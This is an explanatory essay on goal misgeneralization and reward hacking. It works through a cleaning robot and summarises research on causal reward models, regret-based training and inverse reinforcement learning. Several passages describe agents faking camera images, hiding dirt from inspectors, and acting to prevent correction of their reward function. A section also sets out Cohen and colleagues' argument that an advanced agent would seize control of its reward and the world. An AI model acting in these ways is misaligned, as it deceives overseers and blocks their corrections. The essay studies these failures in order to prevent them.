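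The theorem assumes agents that are optimal in every training situation, which real agents are not. Relaxing this assumption probably doesn't make the problem easier, because if training tolerates small losses, goals that only approximately fit the rewards can also remain possible.

### Wouldn't the agent see what its designers meant?

A complete model of the world would include the designers and their reasons for choosing the reward, so an agent with such a model would know that they wanted a clean floor. It might seem odd for a highly intelligent agent to know this and still pursue noise.

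*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* replies that an agent does not choose its own goals in this way. A training algorithm selects them based on how well the resulting behaviour scores and how well the goals suit the algorithm's inductive biases. Understanding a goal also does not give the agent a reason to adopt it.

We can add the designers' wishes to the cleaning robot's causal graph, with an arrow to the reward formula they wrote. The noise robot will then correctly predict that switching on the radio will disappoint them. But this prediction will stop it only if it cares about disappointing them. Suppose another robot's goal were to do whatever its designers meant. It would behave exactly like the others in every training room, so the rewards would not favor it over them.

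People are in a similar position. The same paper suggests that humans evolved a desire for social approval because it correlated with genetic fitness. Someone who learns this is unlikely to stop wanting approval and start trying to have as many children as possible.

Still, I think the objection is partly right, because a system needs some idea of what people want before it can have the goal of doing it. InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English, could also follow them in French. The paper takes this as a sign that the model had learned a general representation of obedience. If understanding people makes the intended goal easier to represent, it may also make training more likely to produce that goal. But the same understanding also makes other goals easier to represent, including getting the approval of whoever assigns the reward.

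An agent might also acquire a goal that is close to the intended one but not identical. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its standard of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can think of many ways to make money, some of the most profitable will probably be honest by its standard but dishonest by ours. The agent may know that we would call them dishonest, but its goal refers to its own standard.

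## Can tracing reward to its causes find the intended goal?

Tracing reward to its causes can rule out goals that merely correlate with reward, but it doesn't reliably identify the intended goal. For example, the cleaning robot's reward traces back to the camera image, not to the clean floor.

Tracing reward to its causes is appealing because many known failures look like mistakes about causes. A learner using what we can call causal reward attribution would credit reward only to features that change the reward when someone intervenes to set them. It would give no credit to the sound of scrubbing, since playing a recording of that sound earns the robot nothing. The right experiment would rule out any goal that fitted the training data only by coincidence.

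Attribution can change what an agent pursues only if something in the agent's design or training uses the result. The robot that pursues noise, for example, does so even though it can already predict that noise earns no reward. A learned reward model provides the most direct link, because the features it credits determine the reward that trains the agent. Most experiments on attribution therefore concern reward models.

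### Accurate predictions and bad policies

In preference-based reward learning, someone compares pairs of behaviours and chooses the better one in each, and a network learns a reward function that predicts the choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this method on three simulated robot tasks. They generated the choices from a known true reward function, so they could compare the learned reward with it. They used 52,326 comparisons and gave the network all the information it needed to work out the true reward.

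| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies did badly because the learned rewards favoured bad behaviour, not because training failed to optimize those rewards. In the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4 under the learned reward, but they scored −42.7 and −5.6 under the true reward.

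The robot in the reaching task folded its arm and spun very fast. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the robot's movements, but the learned reward also increased with the speed of a joint, a non-causal correlate. Causal attribution should prevent this kind of mistake. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs like joint speed.

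The feeding robot made a different mistake. Nearly all the successful examples brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so the learned reward favoured a lower signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, when it should have favoured a shorter distance. The signed difference is 10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 when it is at the mouth, and −10 when it is 10 cm behind. The learned reward rated −10 as the best of these, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

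The position of the spoon affects the true reward, so identifying it as a cause would not have corrected the learned reward. Moving the spoon from 10 cm to 5 cm in front of the mouth increases both rewards. Someone would have had to try positions behind the head to discover the difference between them.

Even a perfect reward model would not fully solve the problem. Tien and colleagues point out that an agent's goal can misgeneralize even when the true reward is present throughout training.

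Training several reward models and combining their scores can make language models more robust but does not fully eliminate reward hacking, according to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025). One possible reason is that reward models trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

### Choosing better comparisons

Another remedy is to ask people about the examples that would best distinguish the candidate causes. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this in six small grid tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. If the agent always goes straight to its destination and stops there, calm water predicts success, even though the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the target has a misleading position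 or colour in most training examples.

Their method, IMPEC, starts with a fixed collection of recorded attempts and a reward model that keeps track of its own uncertainty. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose the attempt whose place in a ranking would be most informative about the reward model's weights.
2. Ask a person to compare it with attempts that are already in the ranking until its place is clear.
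3. Infer how it compares with every other attempt in the ranking, and train the reward model on all these comparisons.

If fifteen attempts are already in order, four answers are enough to place a sixteenth, which gives fifteen new comparisons.

In a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, the average return over five runs rose from 8.70 with standard preference learning to 17.65 with IMPEC, and the standard deviation fell from 12.83 to 1.97. Most of the difference between methods came from how often a run learned the spurious goal. IMPEC helped much less in a task where the agent had to find a particular door, raising the average return from 1.58 to 1.67. Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and they expect the method to be sensitive to mistakes in people's answers.

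IMPEC can choose only among recorded attempts. If the agent never stops anywhere but its destination in those attempts, asking about them won't show whether people care about the destination or the water. Chen and colleagues included a task with random obstacles partly because the obstacles might stop the agent elsewhere and so expose the wrong goal.

### Causal reward models for language models

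Reward models for language models often learn to favour length, formatting or flattery. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to make the reward insensitive to a feature that the designers name in advance. If T is a prompt with its response and Z is the irrelevant feature, they want

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)),

where T(z) is what the prompt and response would have been if Z had taken the value z. For length, this means that a response should get the same reward as the response that would have existed if only its length had been different.

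Such a response is hard to produce, so Wang and colleagues enforce the weaker condition that the reward should be statistically independent of Z. When Z is length, for example, they group responses by length and add a penalty to the training objective if the distribution of rewards differs between groups.

In one test, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected response 20% of the time. They then trained language models with different reward models and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts, compared with 62.64% when the penalty was added. Applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses reduced the share to 19.78%.

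A likely reason for the difference is that the phrase really was more common in the better responses. A perfect reward model would therefore give responses with the phrase a higher average score, which the general penalty would discourage. Within the preferred responses alone, a perfect model's average scores for responses with and without the phrase should differ much less. But in a test on film reviews, the separate penalty lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned music from 73.98% to 55.73%, while reducing a bias related to those mentions.

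Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, take the opposite approach, naming the features that should matter. Their method, Crome, builds extra training pairs from an existing set of questions and answers:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
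3. Crome attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, since neither is relevant to the new question.
4. It keeps mainly the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The ties are needed because a rewrite often changes more than the intended attribute. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the rewritten pairs alone could teach the reward model to favour length. Once both answers are irrelevant, their difference in length remains but the reward model should score them equally. If Δ is the difference between their scores and σ is the logistic function, each tie adds a penalty of

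−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This is lowest when the scores are equal, at about 0.69. If they differ by 2, it rises to about 1.13.

Crome raised the accuracy of one 9-billion-parameter reward model from 81.22% to 87.84% on RewardBench, a standard test. The largest gain was on safety questions, from 77.48% to 87.14%. When the same model was trained a different way, Crome scored 65.83% on difficult chat questions, while an earlier method called RRM scored 69.15%.

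Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. With four answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better 28% of the time, the ordinary model's pick better 14% of the time, and the rest as ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. This is useful evidence of robustness, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one with an unusual flaw that a reward model wrongly rewards.

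*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a more recent method, intended to make the reward depend more on what the user wanted. It measures how well the prompt can be predicted from the response, as a sign that the response addresses the prompt. Adding this measure to training improved the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench by 3.6%.

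These are real improvements, but the methods do not discover what the designers want by tracing the causes of people's preferences. If people like flattery, adding flattery to an answer will increase its chance of approval, and a careful experiment would confirm this. The causal diagram that Wang and colleagues draw has an arrow from the irrelevant feature to people's choices for this reason. Their method removes the influence of flattery only because the designers have already decided that it shouldn't count. (In a footnote, Wang and colleagues explain that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true.)

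Crome relies on a language model to list the relevant features, though it doesn't need a list of irrelevant ones. It assumes that true quality depends only on the listed features. If the list is good, Crome can help a reward model apply it consistently. The list comes from what the language model has learned about good answers, not from interventions on the people who gave the preferences.

### The robot and its camera

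We can test the reply on the cleaning robot without worrying about noisy data. In a dirty training room, setting variables one at a time correctly ruled out noise but left three candidates: scrubbing, the clean floor and the camera image.

We can separate the candidates by setting two variables at once, the floor and the image. Suppose the robot stays idle while we do this, so effort doesn't reduce its reward. It gets the following rewards.

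| | Image shows a dirty floor | Image shows a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Floor is dirty | 0 | 1 |
| Floor is clean | 0 | 1 |

Cleaning the floor has no effect on the reward if the image stays the same, but changing the image changes the reward from 0 to 1 even if the floor stays the same. So the image is the direct cause of the reward, and the floor affects the reward only through the image.

Suppose that a learner is trying to fit the formula

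reward before effort = aG + bM,

where G is 1 if the floor is clean and M is 1 if the image shows a clean floor. In ordinary training rooms G and M are always equal, so any weights with a + b = 1 fit perfectly. They could be 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, or a half each. The joint interventions leave only a = 0 and b = 1. The learner has correctly identified what causes the reward, and in doing so has ruled out the intended goal.

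Joint interventions help rule out upstream causes. If we keep the floor and the image dirty while the robot scrubs, it earns −0.3, so scrubbing's only direct effect on the reward is a penalty. A learner that used this evidence would not confuse cleaning with scrubbing. But if we reject scrubbing because it has no other effect once we fix the floor, we must also reject the floor, since it has no effect once we fix the image.

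Replacing the camera with a person would leave the same problem. The person's judgement would then be the direct cause of the reward, and the robot could earn a reward by getting the person to believe that the floor was clean. An AI assistant that warned the person about dirt under rugs, an example of scalable oversight, would make the person harder to fool. But the person's judgement would still lie on the path from the robot's behaviour to its reward, so, as Ward and colleagues point out, a learning agent would still have an incentive to influence it.

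Telling the learner to prefer earlier causes doesn't work either. The state of the floor comes before the image, but scrubbing comes before the state of the floor, and the command to the robot's motors comes before that. The designers want the robot to stop tracing causes at the floor because they care about the floor, but nothing in the causal graph identifies it as the goal.

### Would an agent run this test itself?

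Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would investigate the source of its reward and conclude that the signal is what matters. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers can measure what they want.

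The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Under what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. Under the proximal model, it equals the number in the camera's view. Both fit the data as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. The agent can then hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

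No experiment could show reward following the number on the box instead of what the camera sees, because that number can reach the agent only through the camera. An agent that adopts the proximal model has a reason to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

The argument makes six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
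2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognizes when information is worth its cost.
3. It does not start out regarding the proximal model as vastly less plausible than the distal one.
4. Experiments are fairly cheap.
5. The actions available to it include some way of gaining lasting control over its reward, which would probably require taking over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

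In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent. That conclusion depends on all six assumptions, but only the first four concern which goal the agent adopts.

A rough calculation shows how assumptions 2 to 4 interact. Suppose an experiment reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit, and the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%. If that model is right, controlling the camera will earn an extra 0.2 at every later step. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 per step, so the experiment is worthwhile if the agent cares about more than 500 future steps. An agent that cares about only the next five should not run it. If the probability is one in a billion, the agent would have to care about more than five billion steps.

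Cohen accepts that some agents will not satisfy the assumptions. For a chess program, winning at chess is a much simpler explanation of its reward than a computer on Earth recording the win, so assumption 3 fails. But the proximal model adds little complexity for an agent that already needs a detailed model of people, computers and cameras. Cohen also suggests designing agents that care only about the near future, or that assume the worst about untried actions. These designs might keep an agent from ever tampering with the camera, but they don't give it better evidence that the box is what matters.

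One of the interviewers suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could still adopt a modified proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button that cancels the reward. But each exception makes the proximal model more complicated, and enough of them might lead the agent to favour the distal one. Cohen would like researchers to study whether this could work. If it did, it would be because the agent prefers simple explanations, since both models would still fit the data.

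The interviewers also raised a more basic objection, from Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* and a follow-up. In training, reward selects some behaviours over others, but the resulting agent need not want reward or even know that it exists. Our noise robot could hold a picture in front of its camera, learn that this earns a reward, and still go back to making noise.

Cohen replies that an agent facing new tasks must learn what counts as success while doing them. For instance, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not we call it reward. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward.

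This reply is fairly convincing for agents that learn their task from feedback while they work. It is weaker for agents that receive no reward after training, because they might keep whatever goal they have acquired. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings, but they could still be common.

Cohen regards an agent that misgeneralizes its goal, for example by continuing to run to the right after its target has moved, as insufficiently open-minded. If it still received rewards, it should try one hypothesis, see what happened and change its behaviour. An agent that did this would probably learn to go to the coin in CoinRun. But if it were just as open-minded about where the reward for the coin came from, it would also consider the equipment that delivers the reward.

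### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent can know that the image directly causes its reward and still have no reason to fake the image, if it doesn't choose its actions by how much reward they will deliver. Everitt, Hutter and Kumar (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems And Solutions In Reinforcement Learning*, propose ways to design such agents. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs.

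*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, recommends a principle called current-RF optimization to prevent an agent from tampering with its reward function (RF). The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that outcome with its current reward function, even if the plan would replace that function.

Suppose our robot is in a room with a dirty floor and a rug, and can also rewrite its reward formula. Rewriting takes 0.1 of effort and makes the formula return 10 whatever happens. The table compares three ways of scoring the robot's plans. The last is a variation that applies the current formula to the predicted state of the floor instead of the predicted image.

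| Plan | Reward actually delivered | Current formula, using the image | Current formula, using the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cover the dirt with the rug | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Rewrite the formula | 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A robot that maximizes the reward actually delivered rewrites the formula. A robot that scores plans with its current formula gains nothing by rewriting it, since the image will still show a dirty floor. But it still rates covering the dirt with the rug as the best plan, because the rug changes the image that the formula scores. Only a robot that scores the predicted state of the floor itself will scrub.

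To build that robot, the designers have to decide that the floor is what matters and identify the part of the robot's world model that represents it. They can't get this information from ordinary training rooms, where the floor and the image always match. In principle, they could supply it by giving a score of 0 to a single example of a dirty floor with a clean image. In the formula aG + bM, that would leave only a = 1 and b = 0. However, the original reward system gives a score of 1 in this situation, so the designers would be stating what they want instead of reporting what causes the reward.

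The agent must also choose its plans using the function its designers wrote. They can arrange this in a planner with an explicit reward function. But a network that learned its behaviour by trial and error may have no such function to replace, and scoring it more carefully during training would not guarantee that the score became its goal.

Using the current function can also make it harder to correct a function that is wrong. Suppose the designers start with the image formula and plan to replace it with the floor formula tomorrow. A robot that judges next week's outcomes by today's formula may predict that the change will lead to fewer clean images for the same effort. It then has a reason to prevent the correction, unless the designers make it plan as if its formula will never change.

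Ward and colleagues discuss another design, path-specific objectives, under which an agent ignores some of the effects of its actions. Their main example is a content recommendation system that could get more clicks by changing what its users like. The designers exclude the system's effect on users' preferences from what it optimizes. The system scores each action by calculating what would happen if those preferences developed as they would under a baseline action, while everything else responded to the action being scored.

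We can do the same with the robot by letting its actions affect the image only through the floor. When the robot considers using the rug, it calculates what the camera would register if the rug were not in the way. The floor would still be dirty, so the plan scores 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Scrubbing changes the floor and scores 0.7, so the robot scrubs, even though its formula refers only to the image.

Here a causal world model helps the robot do what the designers want. The robot needs the model to calculate what the camera would have registered without the rug, and mistakes in the model could lead it to misjudge a plan. Ward and colleagues note that researchers have inferred a suitable model of users' preferences in a toy setting, but doing so for real systems remains an open problem. The designers must also specify which causal paths count. If they allowed the direct path from the rug to the image,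 the same calculation with the same model would give the rug a score of 0.9, and the robot would cover the dirt.

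## Can training on varied interventions separate the goals?

Varied training can separate goals that used to agree, as long as it changes the right variables and the reward stays correct when they change. Two goals look the same in training because certain variables always change together, so the designers should change them independently. If the cheese turns up all over the maze, a mouse that always goes to the corner will miss most of its rewards, and training will push it towards the cheese even if it never works out what causes the reward.

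Varied training can separate the goals only if it has interventional diversity, meaning it covers situations in which someone has changed the variables independently of one another. The CoinRun agents trained on many different layouts, but these did not separate the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization, because an agent trained without one tends to memorize sequences of actions and has no robust abilities that it could use toward the wrong goal.

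### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin randomly placed in different shares of the training levels. They then tested the agents with every coin placed at random and counted how often each one missed the coin and ran on to the end. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels made this failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. In the 2% case, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most about 2% of its training reward, so a fairly weak incentive was enough to change what the agents pursued.

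The goals were harder to separate in the maze. The cheese could be in a different place in each training level, but only within a region around the upper right corner. As the experimenters enlarged this region, the agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze. However, they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner was already an imperfect guide to the cheese when the region was much smaller.

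One likely explanation is that the cheese never moved far enough. If it is always within a few squares of the corner, an agent can do well by going to the corner and then looking around. This agent no longer pursues the corner itself, but it will still go the wrong way when the cheese is on the other side of the maze. So varying the position only slightly may replace a crude proxy with a better one instead of with the intended goal. In CoinRun, by contrast, few levels had a displaced coin, but in those levels it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

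### How rare can the varied levels be?

Training that maximizes average reward can neglect situations that rarely come up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out when this can leave an agent with a proxy goal. Because real training is never perfect, they assume it finds a policy whose average return is within a small error ε of the best possible. For simplicity, returns here lie between 0 and 1.

They call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Let α be the share of such levels in training and β their share in deployment. In all other levels, any policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.

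By Theorem 1, if α is no greater than ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment but falls short on the intended goal by more than βC. For example, if ε = 0.01, α = 0.005, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, training may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner and falls short on the intended goal by more than 0.45.

1. In 99.5% of training levels, going to the corner is also the best way to get the cheese, so the mouse loses nothing.
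2. In the other 0.5%, it can lose at most 1, the whole return. Its average loss in training is therefore at most 0.005.
3. This is less than 0.01, so training may settle on this policy.
4. In deployment, the mouse loses more than 0.5 in 90% of levels. Its average loss is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

If the designers raised the share of distinguishing levels to 2%, the same mouse would lose more than 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 in training, which is too much. But a mouse that went to the corner in only a quarter of those levels would lose at most 0.005, so training might still produce it.

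Theorem 2 concerns a different objective, minimax expected regret. Training minimizes the policy's largest regret in any level, rather than maximizing its average return over a fixed mix of levels. Regret is the gap between the policy's return and the best return possible in that level. We can imagine an adversary that picks the level where each policy's regret is largest. If a mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary picks a maze with the cheese somewhere else, however rare such mazes were to begin with.

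In these games the agent can see the whole level, so one policy can in principle be optimal in every level and have zero regret. If training comes within 0.01 of this ideal, the policy's regret is at most 0.01 in every level. The policy therefore also falls at most 0.01 short of optimal in deployment, compared with more than 0.45 for the other mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best for every possible mix of levels must approximately minimize the worst-case regret.

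The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two mazes look identical to the mouse but require opposite turns, so that the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve is 0.3. A mouse that has a regret of 0.3 in every maze with displaced cheese would then do as well by this measure as one that always went straight to the cheese, because both would have a worst-case regret of 0.3. The paper suggests that a refined version of the objective could address this.

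Theorem 1 shows only what average-reward training permits. Whether the mouse learns to go to the corner depends on its inductive bias, which the theorem does not model. Theorem 2 has a different limitation, since finding the exact worst case would require knowing the best possible return in every level.

### Searching for the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested approximate methods in three small grid games. In one, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner of the maze. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode. The third is a version of Keys and Chests, in which most mazes have three keys and ten chests and the distinguishing ones have ten keys and three chests. They compared three kinds of training:

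- Domain randomization, the standard method, draws levels from a fixed mix.
- Prioritized level replay keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those.
- ACCEL does the same, but also makes random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high.

With domain randomization, agents in the corner and key games generally pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents were competent even when they failed, since they did well in ordinary levels and reliably reached the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere.

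The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases, because they found these levels and repeated them. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regrets, which the experimenters computed from the best possible return for each maze. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

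Training for longer was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish game, when one level in a thousand distinguished the goals, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as training continued past 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, it did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Prioritized level replay can only repeat levels that have already appeared, so it failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. ACCEL had a similar problem when no distinguishing level appeared, because its edits in the main experiments could not create one. When the edits were allowed to move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL worked even without any distinguishing levels in the original mix, because the experimenters had supplied the missing intervention through the edits.

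A more serious weakness appeared in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization with one estimate of regret. Outside simple games, nobody can compute the best possible return, so a practical method has to estimate it. This estimate of regret subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the best return it has ever achieved there. Suppose the mouse could earn nearly 3 in a maze with three chests, but has never opened more than one. Its best and average returns are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0 when its true regret is almost 2. High returns are harder to reach by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate is least reliable in the mazes that the method needs to find.

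For each method and mix in the corner game, the experimenters also tested one trained agent in 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with better methods generally succeeded with more cheese positions, but some still failed at particular ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the levels where the agent earned the least, but the adversary found mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixes in the corner game, about 80% of the stored levels were impossible, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents learned very little, even in normal mazes. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in an impossible maze, where no policy could have done better.

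A major advantage of the regret-based approach is that the designers don't need to guess the proxy. They need only a large enough range of levels and a reward that is correct in all of them. The paper also suggests that more capable AI systems should be better adversaries, and so better at finding or constructing the rare situations in which an agent goes wrong.

### Inferring an agent's goal from several environments

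Theoretical work on inverse reinforcement learning also supports the idea that varied environments reveal goals, although it concerns a different problem. An observer may be unable to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour in one environment, as on the slippery grid.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. This could be because only x is rewarding, or because a square y also gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. By rearranging the walls, the observer can discover that y is rewarding too, and that the agent prefers y if reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes at most 4.

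They separate this kind of ambiguity, which experiments can remove, from harmless differences such as the scale of the rewards. (No behaviour can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and happens to act as it does.)

An observer who can make any action lead anywhere can measure the rest with a binary search:

1. Give the agent choices between pairs of states until its most and least rewarding states are clear. Score these as 1 and 0.
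2. In each other state, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and the best state with probability 1 − p.
3. Adjust p until the agent is about to switch. If it switches at p = 0.3, the state's reward is 0.7.

The observer can run these tests for many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The procedure resembles the one that recovers a causal model from a doctor's prescriptions, except that the observer now sets the probabilities and finds the utilities, instead of using known utilities and the switching point to find a probability.

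Real observers have less control. Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square gives the agent a reward of 10 and five squares give 1. With a single maze, the best method they found still misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. They then used a greedy algorithm that picks each new maze to maximize the number of remaining reward functions it is guaranteed to rule out. They prove that this algorithm needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

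According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, two environments are sometimes enough to separate the goals. They assume an agent that chooses better actions more often but never rules out the others. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The agent's behaviour in one environment gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 30 numbers for 40 unknowns, which leaves 10 undetermined.

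Watching the same agent in a second environment, or with a different discount factor, can determine the rewards except for a constant added to all of them. The two environments must differ enough in where actions lead. If they are nearly the same, small errors in estimating the agent's behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred rewards. Cao and colleagues also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which excludes pairs like the two reward functions on the slippery grid.

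In all these results, an observer infers the goal of an agent that pursues it well in every environment. The goal is already fixed, and the observer's experiments don't change it. Training must instead produce an agent with a particular goal. Langosco and colleagues compare the two problems because in both, several reward functions fit everything that has happened so far. But this similarity doesn't show that theorems about identifying an agent's goal also apply to instilling one.

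The results are more directly useful for checking an agent after training. Designers could put the agent in many different situations and work out its goal, as Brown and Young did with coloured objects. This could reveal a wrong goal before deployment, but the designers would still have to correct the goal. The theorems may not apply if the agent pursues different goals in different environments.

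The noise robot would still be a problem if the roles were reversed and the agent watched its designers in several environments to infer what they want, because the robot can know what they want and still pursue noise.

### More rooms for the cleaning robot

Suppose we add new rooms to the cleaning robot's training. The table compares the intended behaviour with that of a robot that pursues a proxy.

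| Room added to training | Intended behaviour | Proxy behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Floor already clean | does nothing, 1 | scrubs anyway, 0.7 |
| Dirty floor, with a radio | scrubs, 0.7 | switches on the radio, −0.1 |
| Dirty floor, with a rug, scored by camera | scrubs, 0.7 | covers the dirt, 0.9 |
| Dirty floor, with a rug, scored by an inspector | scrubs, 0.7 | covers the dirt, −0.1 |

The clean rooms work as predicted in the reply. If they make up a quarter of training, the robots that pursue scrubbing or noise lose 0.075 on average, which provides a training signal that can change them. The noise robot loses more in rooms with a radio. But neither kind of room affects the robot that pursues the camera reading, because the camera reads every floor correctly.

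Rooms with a rug separate the camera reading from the clean floor, but because the reward depends on the camera reading, they favour the robot that pursues that reading. The more such rooms we add, the more strongly training favours covering the dirt. If they make up half of training, this robot earns 0.1 more reward on average than the robot that pursues a clean floor.

Regret-based training would make this worse. A robot that always does the intended thing has no regret in the other rooms, but in a room with a rug it has a regret of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. An adversary looking for high regret would pick the rooms with rugs, and so train the robot to use the rugs. Theorem 2 still holds, but it guarantees good performance only on the reward function as written. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues need the reward to be reliable in the distinguishing levels.

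With an inspector who looks under the rug, covering the dirt scores 0.8 less than scrubbing. Training now favours scrubbing and would soon select against a robot that cared only about the camera. But the inspector's report is a new mediator. A robot that pursues a favourable report, like the AI that says whatever its evaluator will believe, behaves perfectly wherever the inspector is right.

To separate the goal of a favourable report from the goal of a clean floor, we need a room where the inspector is wrong. Suppose the inspector never moves the cupboard, and pushing dirt under it takes 0.1 of effort. A robot that does this gets a favourable report and earns 0.9, so we have the same problem as with the camera.

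Training in more rooms would not solve this. If we score every room the same way, the reward always follows the inspector's report, so in no room can the agent get more reward for a clean floor than for a favourable report.

Better inspection still helps. If the inspector moves the cupboard, the robot has to clean behind it to get a good report, which leaves fewer rooms where the report could be wrong about the floor. The designers can also test the robot with dirt they have hidden themselves, since they know where to check for it. A goal of satisfying very thorough inspectors might be close enough to the intended goal for most purposes. That goal is less reassuring if the robot will later work in offices with careless inspectors, because a robot that pursues the report it will actually get can go back to hiding dirt there.

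### When can designers vary the right thing?

A new training situation can favour the intended goal over the proxy only if the designers can change the variable that separates the two. The reward must also be correct after the change, and the situation must be similar enough to deployment for the agent to behave the same way in both.

Some variables are easy to change. If every door in a maze is red, the designers can paint some blue. A few situations can also separate many variables. With 20 on/off variables, five situations are enough to give each variable its own pattern, so that no two always agree. But this assumes that the designers know which variables to include and can set each one freely. If the simulator contains no radios, for example, an adversary can't select a room with one.

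Other variables, such as the robot's future years of work in offices, are much harder to change. To separate the goal of earning those years from the goal of getting reward, the designers would have to make the robot's future work independent of its reward, and the robot would have to believe they had done so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that their approach may need different assumptions if no situation that distinguishes the goals is available before deployment. They point to research on agents that recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do, with some penalty for asking.

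The reward function is often hardest to get right in the situations that best separate the goals, because people have had the least reason to test it there. The designers can score a few such cases by hand, but an adversary that generates thousands of them will probably find some that nobody has considered.

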